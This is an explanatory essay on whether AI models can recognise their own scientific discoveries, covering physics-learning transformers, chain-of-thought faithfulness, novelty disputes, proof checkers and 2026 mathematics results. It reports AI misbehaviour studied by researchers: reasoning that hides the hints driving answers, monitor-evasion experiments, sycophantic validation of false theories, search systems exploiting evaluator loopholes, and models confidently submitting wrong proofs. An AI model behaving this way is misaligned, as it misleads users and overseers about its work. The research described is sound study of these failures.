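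Scientific laws are premises from which many predictions follow. A model could learn the predictions without the law, as *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed with simulated planets. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. It predicted where the planets would go next nearly perfectly, scoring above 0.9999 on R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect.

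The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had been using Newton's law should have needed few examples, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. But when given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, this model predicted the rest poorly.

They also trained it on forces from about 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

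In a small additional test, three commercial reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. They had to supply the missing numbers without being told that these were forces. The results were mostly poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data.

In this test, the researchers supplied the trajectories. *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries*, a popular account from The Algorithmic Bridge, relies heavily on the test but wrongly reports that the commercial models predicted the trajectories accurately. The test covered only five solar systems, and it shows that the models of 2025 often failed to recognise an unlabelled quantity.

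Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the main result to how Vafa and colleagues set up the model. Vafa and colleagues sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and the model began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never learned a good map of space, so it couldn't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer exact coordinates and added random noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions it could use and measured how well they could read different quantities from its internal activity.

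| Past positions available | Force (best R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model seems to have fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, as Johannes Kepler might have done. With only two, it had too little information for that and represented the force instead. A transformer can therefore learn something like Newton's law, but the researchers got this result by limiting the model to two positions, which suits Newton's mechanics because the next position depends only on the last two. They also knew to look for a force. The model with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so fitting ellipses gave a lower loss.

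The two models differ less than they seem to. Given his laws of motion, Newton could derive the force from the ellipse as well as the ellipse from the force, so a model that represents ellipses already has a premise from which the force on the planet follows. Newton's law of gravitation is the better premise because it also covers tides, comets and falling apples. That advantage doesn't help a model trained only on planets. It might help one trained on a wider range of phenomena, though neither study tested this.

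### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model predicts the text of its explanation just as it predicted the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, and researchers can test this by changing something in the prompt and seeing how the model responds.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used prompts that pushed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards a particular answer. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was (A). These changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, but the researchers found only one explanation that mentioned them among 426 that supported the answer the prompt favoured.

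The explanations gave other reasons. Asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen", a model normally answered that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the examples favoured "implausible", its explanation was that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf.

Models that reason at length before answering do somewhat better. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the prompt's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning had mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to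 follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

A model that leaves a hint out of its written reasoning may still have relied on the rest of that reasoning. These hints were also easy to use without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) repeated similar experiments with harder tasks. When a model needed several steps to use the information, the steps appeared in its written reasoning. This is encouraging for research questions, because most interesting results take several steps.

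Models also give unfaithful explanations when no hint has been planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and argued for each answer. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A model with a low rate rarely contradicts itself in this way, but its explanations could still leave out what decided its answer.

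Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and combining them gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

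People also misreport the reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and several presumably cited the fabric instead.

### When it matters where a reason came from

The model's explanation that it carried the one was a false description of how it computed the answer, but it was still a good justification, because anyone who follows the steps will see that 36 and 59 make 95.

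A valid proof works in the same way. If each step follows from earlier ones, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. This holds whether the author worked forwards from the premises or guessed the result and then filled in the steps. Readers can check the proof line by line, or by computer if it is formal enough, without trusting whoever wrote it. So a model that can't report its real reasons could still justify a mathematical discovery.

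Reasons for an empirical claim are different, because they are usually a selection from a larger body of evidence, and how much they prove depends on who selected them and how. Suppose that 80% of trials favour a drug if it works, and 20% do if it doesn't. Five trials picked at random that all favour the drug are

(0.8 / 0.2)⁵ = 1,024

times as likely if the drug works, which is overwhelming evidence. Now suppose that there have been 20 trials, and that a model has already settled on the answer and goes looking for five favourable ones. If the drug works, it will almost certainly find them. If the drug doesn't work, it will still find them 37% of the time. The same five trials are now only 2.7 times as likely if the drug works.

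Each trial the model cites may be real and favour the drug, so a reader who checks them one by one may find nothing wrong. Similarly, GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories could support a false conclusion with statements that were each accurate. The reader still needs to know whether the model based its answer on the trials or picked trials to fit an answer it already had, and the experiments on hints suggest that the model's own account of this is unreliable.

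Readers can protect themselves by asking for all 20 trials, fixing the rule for choosing trials before anybody looks at the results, or running a new trial. Any of these makes an empirical claim more like a proof, because its support no longer depends on how the model arrived at the claim.

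## Can a model tell that something it has produced is new?

Reading a proof carefully can show that it is correct, but not that it is new, because novelty depends on what other people have written. If two mathematicians prove the same theorem a year apart, both proofs may be correct, but only the earlier one established a new result.

A model can't search its training text to check whether something it has produced is new, and it may be unable to recall a passage from that text. The probability it gives a sentence is a weak clue. A memorised sentence gets a high probability, but so may the answer to a routine sum that nobody has written down before, and an old result in unfamiliar wording may get a low one.

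### New to whom?

A claim is new to a model if nothing in its training text states it, and new to the literature if nobody has published it. A claim can be new in only one of these senses, because the training text may omit an old journal article or include a forum comment whose idea no journal has printed. A claim can be new in either sense without being important.

In a blog post, Andy Masley describes asking Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would cost as much as renovating Union Station in Washington, DC. Claude answered roughly half a billion and gave sources. Masley counts this as new knowledge because the answer was sourced and he doubts that anyone had believed it before, though he adds that two Google searches would have been enough to work it out. He thinks that people who say AI can't create new knowledge really mean new concepts, and he has some sympathy with that narrower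 claim. He finds it hard to imagine a current model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them.

Masley could be confident that his estimate was new because nobody else had a reason to make it. A model could reason in the same way, but this reasoning is less reliable for valuable results, because other people have probably looked for them and may have found them.

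Counting new results can mislead for the same reason. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) gives the example of GNoME, an AI system whose developers announced 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023. Experts later showed that a significant portion of these were chemically unstable or trivial variations on known compounds.

### What a failed search is worth

Mossel mainly examines claims that language models have made discoveries, and he finds four problems with how researchers report them. The training text is mostly private, and even someone who could search it might miss a result that is worded differently or written in another language. Developers keep updating their models, so repeating an experiment may be impossible. Researchers rarely publish the whole conversation, in which they may have given the model hints. They also rarely report failed attempts, or what they could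 have achieved without the model.

He would like developers to publish the training program, the training text and the model itself, and researchers to publish the full conversation. He notes that IBM has released the first three for its Granite models, so this is possible, but no major commercial model comes with its training text.

A near-duplicate in the training text shows that a model's result isn't new, but doesn't show how the model reached it. A student can work out a proof for herself even if it is in a textbook she read years ago. Mossel presents the choice as one between reasoning and plagiarism and treats a near-duplicate as evidence of plagiarism, which is too simple.

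His account of how old results come to be called new is more convincing. He writes that models usually avoid claiming a discovery. When a user asks, the model reports that it couldn't find the result by searching, and the user then declares the result new.

The value of such a report depends on how good the search was and how likely the result was to be new before the search. Suppose that 10 of every 100 results are new, and that a search finds 80% of the old ones. It will miss 18 of the 90 old results, so a result it doesn't find has only a 36% chance of being new. A search that found 98% of the old results would raise that chance to 85%.

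### Ten problems that were not open

In October 2025, a successful search caused the confusion. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. It lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 remain unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Erdős stated some of them so unclearly that Bloom had to decide what they meant (Quanta Magazine, 2026). This must make earlier solutions harder to find, since whoever solved a problem may have worded it differently.

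eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives the order of events. Another mathematician, Mark Sellke, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found references to published solutions that he hadn't known about. "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, The Decoder explains.

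The false claim of novelty was Weil's, and he later deleted it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had regurgitated answers from the internet "as its own". That doesn't fit Bloom's account, in which GPT-5 supplied references and correctly showed that the problems were not open, a useful result for anyone thinking of working on them.

Models have since helped to solve Erdős problems that really were open, but they can more easily show that a result is old than that it is new. A single reference can prove that a result is old, but however many searches fail, they could all have missed an earlier source.

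### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, a model judged that something it had found was new. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes.

Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave it five examples. About 950 agents, copies of the model that can plan and carry out tasks, worked for 21 hours, picking out about 3,500 candidates and narrowing these down to 20.

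The scientists' instructions hadn't mentioned repeated sequences. But when one agent read a stretch of viral DNA as plain text, it called the stretch "spectacular" because it could see an array of repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and the scientific literature, and wrote a report for the scientists. Goel (2026) points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that biologists already knew the enzyme. Its position beside the repeats and a second, unexplained protein seemed new.

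If this account is complete, it is a good example of a model recognising that something might be new. The agent picked out a pattern nobody had told it to look for, gave reasons for thinking it interesting, and checked whether other people had described it. This case doesn't fit Sutton's fear that a model will lose its good ideas because it can't recognise them.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that the group had used Claude for much of that time, and that Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the systems. The group had also analysed the published experiment that Claude later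 used to support its finding. The group hadn't published any of this, though a company Mestre once advised had applied for a patent covering the enzymes.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that his work was used. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

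Whether the finding was new depends on which account is right. If Anthropic's is, the system was new to the model and apparently to the published literature, but not to specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about these systems from talking with Mestre. Claude couldn't have learned that from a literature search. If Mestre's drafts were in the training text, Claude could have been repeating his idea without being able to tell. If Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than they reported, they did some of the recognising. Of the items on Mossel's list, the full instructions would show how much guidance Claude had, and a searchable training text would show whether it contained Mestre's work.

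It's also too early to judge the finding's importance. Nobody knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the report when Anthropic published it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said that most of the work lies in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". We would also need to know what became of the other 19 candidates to estimate how reliable the agents' judgement is.

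### False breakthroughs

Models also make the opposite mistake, assuring people that a worthless theory is a breakthrough. By 2025 this had happened often enough that a LessWrong contributor wrote a guide for the people affected, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025). The typical victim has never published research in the field and has had a long conversation with a model, or one in which the model remembers earlier chats. The theory is often about physics, mathematics or consciousness, and the model may have told the person that having doubts about the theory is a sign that it is right. The guide estimates, without giving a count, that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, which is easy to believe.

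*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, New York Times, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, over three weeks that they had invented a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him. When he finally described the situation to Google's Gemini, it told him that the chance of the discovery being real was close to zero.

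Human ratings during post-training are one likely cause of this flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. For example, the assistants praised the same argument more when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. The researchers also found that, in the human ratings developers use for training, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

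Newer models still accept false claims in mathematics. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) built *BrokenMath* by altering recent competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but still produced a "proof" 29% of the time. A user who asks a model to prove a mistaken theorem could therefore receive an invalid proof.

The LessWrong guide recommends giving the theory to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory turned off. The suggested prompt doesn't mention that the user wrote the theory, and it requests probabilities that the work is valid or mistaken. The guide warns against showing the criticism to the original model, which will probably explain it away, and notes that the new model may also start flattering the user once it can infer what the user wants.

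This advice assumes that a model can often recognise a bad theory when nothing in the conversation encourages it to approve. Brooks's experience with Gemini fits that assumption, and so does a test in which Hill and Freedman had other chatbots take over partway through his conversation with ChatGPT and found that they responded much as ChatGPT had. The conversation, and not only the model's knowledge, therefore seems partly at fault. But nobody has shown how often a fresh model would reject a real breakthrough. A model that dismissed every amateur theory would be right nearly every time, because nearly all such theories are wrong.

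### Rating the novelty of research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a model's ordinary research proposals with those of specialists in language processing. Of the more than 100 specialists recruited, some wrote proposals and others rated these and the model's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's proposals as more novel but slightly less feasible.

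The model was much worse at judging the proposals. Human reviewers agreed with one another 56% of the time about which proposals belonged near the top and which near the bottom, and the best automatic judge agreed with them 53% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are for overall quality, not novelty alone. Because the human reviewers agreed so little, the figures reflect the experts' uncertainty as much as the models' poor judgement. The model also had trouble noticing its own repetition, since only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct.

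Experts who rate a proposal as novel usually mean that they haven't seen the idea before. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts concluded that 24% were paraphrases of existing work or had borrowed substantially from it. Automatic plagiarism detectors did badly at finding these cases because the wording was different. This supports Mossel's warning about restated results, and it suggests that a high novelty rating means little if the person or model giving it hasn't searched the literature.

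Giving a model a search tool should therefore help, and the evidence suggests that it does. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, Lin, Peng and Fang (2024) showed models pairs of papers published two to ten years apart and asked which was more novel. The models did better when the researchers also gave them similar papers to compare. But the researchers counted the later paper as the right answer in every pair, so a model could do well by recognising what had become fashionable.

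*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's judgements of novelty with those of experts. The system collects possibly related papers, a model reorders them by how closely they match the idea's purpose and method, and another step then decides whether the idea is new. Its agreement with the experts was about 13% higher than that of earlier systems. Some of those systems also searched for papers, so the quality of the search matters too.

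A poor literature search can even give false confidence that an idea is new. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found that the automated research system searched the literature and still labelled well-established ideas as novel. One was micro-batching, a standard way of dividing up the examples used to train a network.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers testing a current model can rarely be sure what text it was trained on. If a model is trained only on text written up to a certain date, any later discovery should be new to it, and researchers already know which later ideas turned out to be right.

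AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes such a model, which Michael Hla trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. It had 3.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Hla filtered out references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics, trained the model further on about 2,600 old physics texts, and taught it to follow instructions with about 53,000 questions and answers. This is close to the experiment that could test Zahavy's claim that language models can't reach principles like Einstein's.

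Hla then gave the model observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model sometimes wrote that "light is made up of definite quantities of energy", which is roughly what Planck proposed in 1900. It also suggested that gravity and acceleration are "locally equivalent", which was Einstein's idea about free fall. But it made these remarks inconsistently, often in the middle of incoherent reasoning. Hla thinks the most likely explanation is that the older books already contained the vocabulary and concepts that make such phrases probable.

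The model had produced the right ideas without showing that it could recognise them. We can pick them out because we know what physicists concluded later. A model that recognised them would have chosen them consistently over its other answers and built on them. Hla had also done part of the work by choosing which observations to show it, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to decide which of many unexplained results was worth investigating.

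We also can't be certain that the ideas were new to the model. A library may misdate a book, or a modern editor may have added a preface or footnotes. Training questions written by a modern person or model may also contain hints. The phrase "locally equivalent" is so close to how a physicist would put it today that modern knowledge may have leaked into the training data. Gwern, a writer on AI, suggested in a Hacker News discussion that libraries may have preserved and scanned some old documents because their authors turned out to be on the right track. A collection of old text could then favour the right ideas even if every date in it were correct.

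*College student's "time travel" AI experiment accidentally outputs real 1834 history* describes how Hayk Grigorian kept out modern vocabulary by training small models from scratch on more than 7,000 books, newspapers and legal documents published in London between 1800 and 1875. He didn't adapt an existing model because it would have kept what it had learned about the modern world. One of his models wrote a passage that happened to match real events of 1834. Its training text covered that year, so this was probably recall. But nothing in the model's output distinguished this passage from invented ones, so somebody had to look it up.

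The talkie model, trained on English text from before 1931, is larger, with 13 billion parameters. According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*, its makers measured how improbable the model rated descriptions of later events and gave it programming problems, and they too had trouble with leaks. Relativity would be a poor test of this model, because newspapers had been covering it for more than a decade by 1931. Programming is a better test, since a computer can check the answers and nobody was writing software in 1930.

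In all these experiments, the researchers knew which ideas were new, so the models never had to judge novelty. The models' makers could test whether the models can do so, because the training text is a fixed collection that they can search. They could give a model a mix of equally plausible claims, some of which appear in its training text in other words and some of which don't, and ask it which are which. If the model could separate them without searching, it could to some extent recognise what was in its training text. It could still be wrong about whether a claim was new to the literature, since no collection contains everything people have published.

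## What changes when the model's output is checked?

A model's failure to recognise its own correct answers matters less if something else can check them. A program can score a design, a proof checker can go through a proof line by line, and an experiment can test a prediction. The model still has to judge for itself anything the check doesn't cover.

### Generate, test and keep

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model that writes programs with an automatic evaluator that scores them. It keeps the better programs and has the model modify them, which closely follows Sutton's pattern of variation, evaluation and selective retention. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the loop with a problem about circles. The model writes a function that proposes where to put the centres, and the evaluator calculates how large the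 circles can be.

For example, suppose the task is to fit two equal circles, as large as possible, into a square with sides of length 1. The model first puts the centres side by side, at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5), and the evaluator returns a radius of 0.25. The model then tries a diagonal, with centres at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). The radius rises to 0.283, so the system keeps this version. A third attempt moves the centres out to (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), but the circles now reach the sides of the square at a radius of 0.2, so the system drops this version. After enough rounds, the radius should approach the best possible value, about 0.293.

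The model doesn't have to identify the better proposal, because a calculation does that. The rarity of good candidates also matters much less. If the check never accepts a false candidate, every candidate it accepts is real, even if only one in a billion is. Rarity then only means that the search takes more time and computation.

But the evaluator proves very little. A score of 0.283 shows that two circles of that radius fit, but it doesn't rule out larger ones. *Evolving Local Corrections* stresses that AlphaEvolve did not prove theorems in the paper's experiments. Mathematicians had to design a score that reflected the problem they cared about, interpret the results as conjectures or proof sketches, and supply the missing arguments.

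According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), the view of science behind such systems is roughly that knowing something means constructing an object that a verifier accepts. This approach works for algorithms, proofs and code, and AlphaEvolve has been useful for scheduling work in data centres and multiplying matrices. It doesn't work in fields where nobody can write the verifier.

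### Passing the test without solving the problem

An evaluator can also be wrong, and a search is good at finding its errors. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, some problems called for a function that is positive everywhere, but a program can check only a limited number of points, so a function could pass the check without meeting the requirement.

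Suppose the program checks x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all of those points, so it passes, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. A person who proposed this function would probably be cheating, but AlphaEvolve could produce it without intending to cheat, because it keeps whatever scores well.

An evaluator that wrongly accepts one ordinary candidate in a million may be much less reliable inside the loop, because a search through many millions of candidates will probably find a few that it wrongly accepts, and the system will then produce more like them. The same paper reports loopholes where a cheap language model did part of the judging.

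### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which both a theorem and its proof are code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel can check a proof about all whole numbers without testing them one by one, so there are no gaps between test points to exploit.

A model could also cheat by proving a statement that merely resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or adding the conclusion as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain how they guard against this when testing AI systems on open problems. Their checker, Comparator, requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy exactly and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. It also rechecks the whole proof with the kernel,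 on a separate copy of Lean that the model can't alter. We then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates them.

We also have to trust that the trusted copy states the intended problem. One Erdős problem asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, which mathematicians can measure in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, and it remains open for a third. Lean can check a proof or disproof of each version, but somebody has to decide which one Erdős meant.

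A Lean certificate also doesn't show that the written paper that comes with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof showed that the theorem was true, but the written proof Astra had been asked to translate was still wrong.

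This is unsurprising when success means only that Lean accepts the code. The model revises its translation until it passes, and the easiest way to do that is often to repair or replace the argument. A valid Lean proof is therefore no evidence that the model could tell the original argument was faulty.

### The mathematical results of 2026

The difference between a theorem and its written proof mattered for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether solutions that start out smooth can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as the fluid's speed, grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving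 problems*.

OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. In one place, the paper claims to bound a function's first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

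The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up, but mathematicians who hope to learn from the paper will have to check its argument themselves.

Adamczewski and Bloom's test gives better evidence of what models can do unaided, because they fixed the problems in advance and reported every failure. The test is a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, with 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but use up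 its budget before it finishes turning the argument into Lean code.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the web page for Epoch AI's benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release. GPT-5 had earlier found solutions that were already in print, but that is unlikely to have happened here because nobody knew of a proof for any of the 68 in August.

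That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain errors.

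Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, hypotheses and citations, Mint reports. OpenAI says that it found the errors in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Experts could not have read all 722 manuscripts carefully in a day, so having only three withdrawals doesn't show that the error rate is low.

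Officially, people selected the results. OpenAI chose the problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answered one problem, the model had a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. To judge whether it recognised its successes, we would need to know what it did with the other 3,600 or so. A model that admitted defeat on most of them would probably be better at this than one that wrote a confident proof every time and left OpenAI to find the good ones.

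OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. His caution concerns how the model found the proofs. If a theorem has a Lean proof of the right statement, it holds regardless of how much help the model had.

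Lean also can't establish that a result is new. In August, OpenAI announced ten results with Lean proofs and said there had been no progress on the main result for each problem in at least a decade. Experts who read the papers told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published its model's work on two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Outsiders therefore can't evaluate the proof yet. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

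### Learning from a checker

A checker can also be used during training, and the model may then keep some of what it learned after the checker is gone. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is based on this idea. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and the checker accepts two attempts. If each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward, so a successful attempt gets +0.75 and a failed one gets −0.25. The training program then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely.

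This text includes the working as well as the final answer. If attempts in which the model tests a special case or abandons a bad approach succeed more often, training will make testing and abandoning more common. Judging its own work well is one way for the model to earn the reward, though the reward doesn't require it. So a model could plausibly learn to evaluate its own work from a checker that returns only pass or fail. It is harder to say whether the model could then evaluate work that no program can check.

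There is some evidence that it can. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It wrote ordinary proofs without any tools, and former medallists graded them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports an OpenAI researcher's statements that the model had very little training specific to the competition, and that the company used the same reinforcement learning system for its general-purpose agent. Proofs in English have no automatic checker like Lean, so the model had presumably learned something about which arguments work. But OpenAI didn't explain how it had rewarded the model in training, and competition problems are much closer to checkable exercises than research is.

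First Proof is a harder test, made up of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. Experts judged the answers. In the first round, early in 2026, publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable. OpenAI also tried the problems with an internal model and some human supervision. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI concluded that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, and that one it had been confident about was wrong.

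Models did better in the second round, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Four AI systems made 39 submissions on ten new problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. If each system submitted at most one proof per problem, they declined to submit only once in 40 opportunities, and at least 11 of their proofs failed. They may have faced no penalty for submitting a doubtful proof, so this doesn't cleanly test whether they could recognise one.

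The models' ability to produce proofs thus seems to have carried over better than their ability to reject bad ones. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining questions they couldn't answer.

### Research without a checker

Most research questions have no formal statement that a model could prove or disprove. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions. Each came from a machine learning paper that its authors had submitted to a conference but not made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and web access to write their own paper. The original authors then reviewed it as they would a conference submission.

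The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their early ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. They tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent.

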